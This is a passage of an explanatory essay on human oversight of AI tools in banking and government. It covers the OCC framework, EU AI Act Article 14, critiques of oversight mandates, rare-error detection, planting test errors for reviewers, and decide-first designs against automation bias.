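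But the framework imposes no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Since 2 November, the OCC and the FDIC have also been under a stricter standard, which lets them formally demand that a bank fix a problem only if there is an actual breach of banking law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked regulators to drop policies of this kind, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed for AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

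The critics are right that a bank could now neglect its chatbots for some time without receiving a formal complaint. This weaker enforcement matters more than the exclusion, because SR 11-7 would not have covered most chatbots either, and examiners now have a document about chatbots, which they lacked before.

### A person who can say no

The OCC's examiners distinguish two kinds of human review. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each output before anyone uses it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC considers whether these people have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. The OCC also warns against reducing their role to "a nominal click".

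The European Union's AI Act goes further by making human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that score people's credit or decide who gets welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

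The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

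Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when they were given flawed advice. Being able to reject an output also doesn't help an official who has three minutes for each file and whose manager tracks how many files they finish.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of these policies assume they can, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes governments more willing to adopt faulty tools and lets them blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before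 they adopt a tool, and to submit it to public review.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar case about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that developers and policymakers tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and does not test these claims. Unlike Green, they focus mostly on better designs and procedures for the overseers.

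Robodebt is a good test of Green's argument because the harm grew enormously after the department removed most human review. This seems to favour the kind of review officers had done earlier, when they used the computer to choose files and then gathered their own evidence. A clerk who had only the averaged figure and was asked to approve it would have caught few of the false debts. Green's criticism is strongest against review in which the person has no information beyond what the tool supplies.

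### Looking for one error in a thousand

Review gets harder as tools improve, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reviewing loan files is a different task, so the exact figures may not apply. Attention probably still drops, since something similar happens to lawyers whose spot checks keep finding nothing.

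Showing that errors are rare also takes many checks. To be 95% confident that an AI tool makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a bank would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no mistakes, because a tool with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At five minutes per output, the checks would take 250 hours.

A bank can spend 250 hours validating an important tool, but the result applies only to the version it tested. If the vendor updates the tool every month, the bank may learn little about the new version from the old checks. In its summary of the OCC framework, Steptoe likewise says that one round of validation may not be enough when a system's outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and instructions.

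Airports partly address this problem with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. An office could similarly add known errors to the loan files its reviewers check. If a reviewer reads 100 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, he will see about five real errors in 50 working days, far too few to judge him by. Adding two known errors a day would give him another 100 over the same period. If he caught 80 of those, his true catch rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. The tests would also give him more reason to stay alert.

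Someone has to keep the planted errors from reaching customers. The errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot crude fakes may still miss a plausible mistake. Even so, the method lets managers measure whether human review works, which is roughly what Green asked agencies to do.

In the 2011 guidance, the agencies asked banks to record how often staff overrode a model and whether the overrides improved the results. Frequent, successful overrides suggest that the model needs improvement. If a reviewer has approved 20,000 outputs in a row, the tool may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Planting errors in the outputs and checking whether the reviewer catches them would help to tell which.

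### Deciding before the machine does

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether changing when people see an AI's suggestion would keep them thinking. The 199 participants had to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an institution that lets staff choose their own software may end up with the software that does the least to reduce overreliance.

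Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that deciding first may replace some overreliance with underreliance.

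The value of that exchange depends on how often the tool is wrong. For example, a reviewer might follow 95% of a tool's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, but only 88% and 50% if he decides first. Suppose he is also right whenever he rejects a wrong answer and wrong whenever he rejects a correct one. If the tool errs on 30 cases in 100, deciding first reduces his mistakes from about 28 to 23. If it errs on 10 in 100, deciding first raises them from about 13 to 16. The break-even error rate in this example is about 19%.

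An institution could use the procedure only where the tool is weak, such as for the lender's self-employed applicants, and let officers see the score immediately when the applicant is a clerk. This again depends on validation to identify where the tool is weak, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot work out that the score was built on salaried borrowers.

Accountability may also help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Many workplaces hold people accountable for something else, such as the number of files they close. Officials also have a good reason to agree with a tool if they must explain their decisions only when they depart from its answer.
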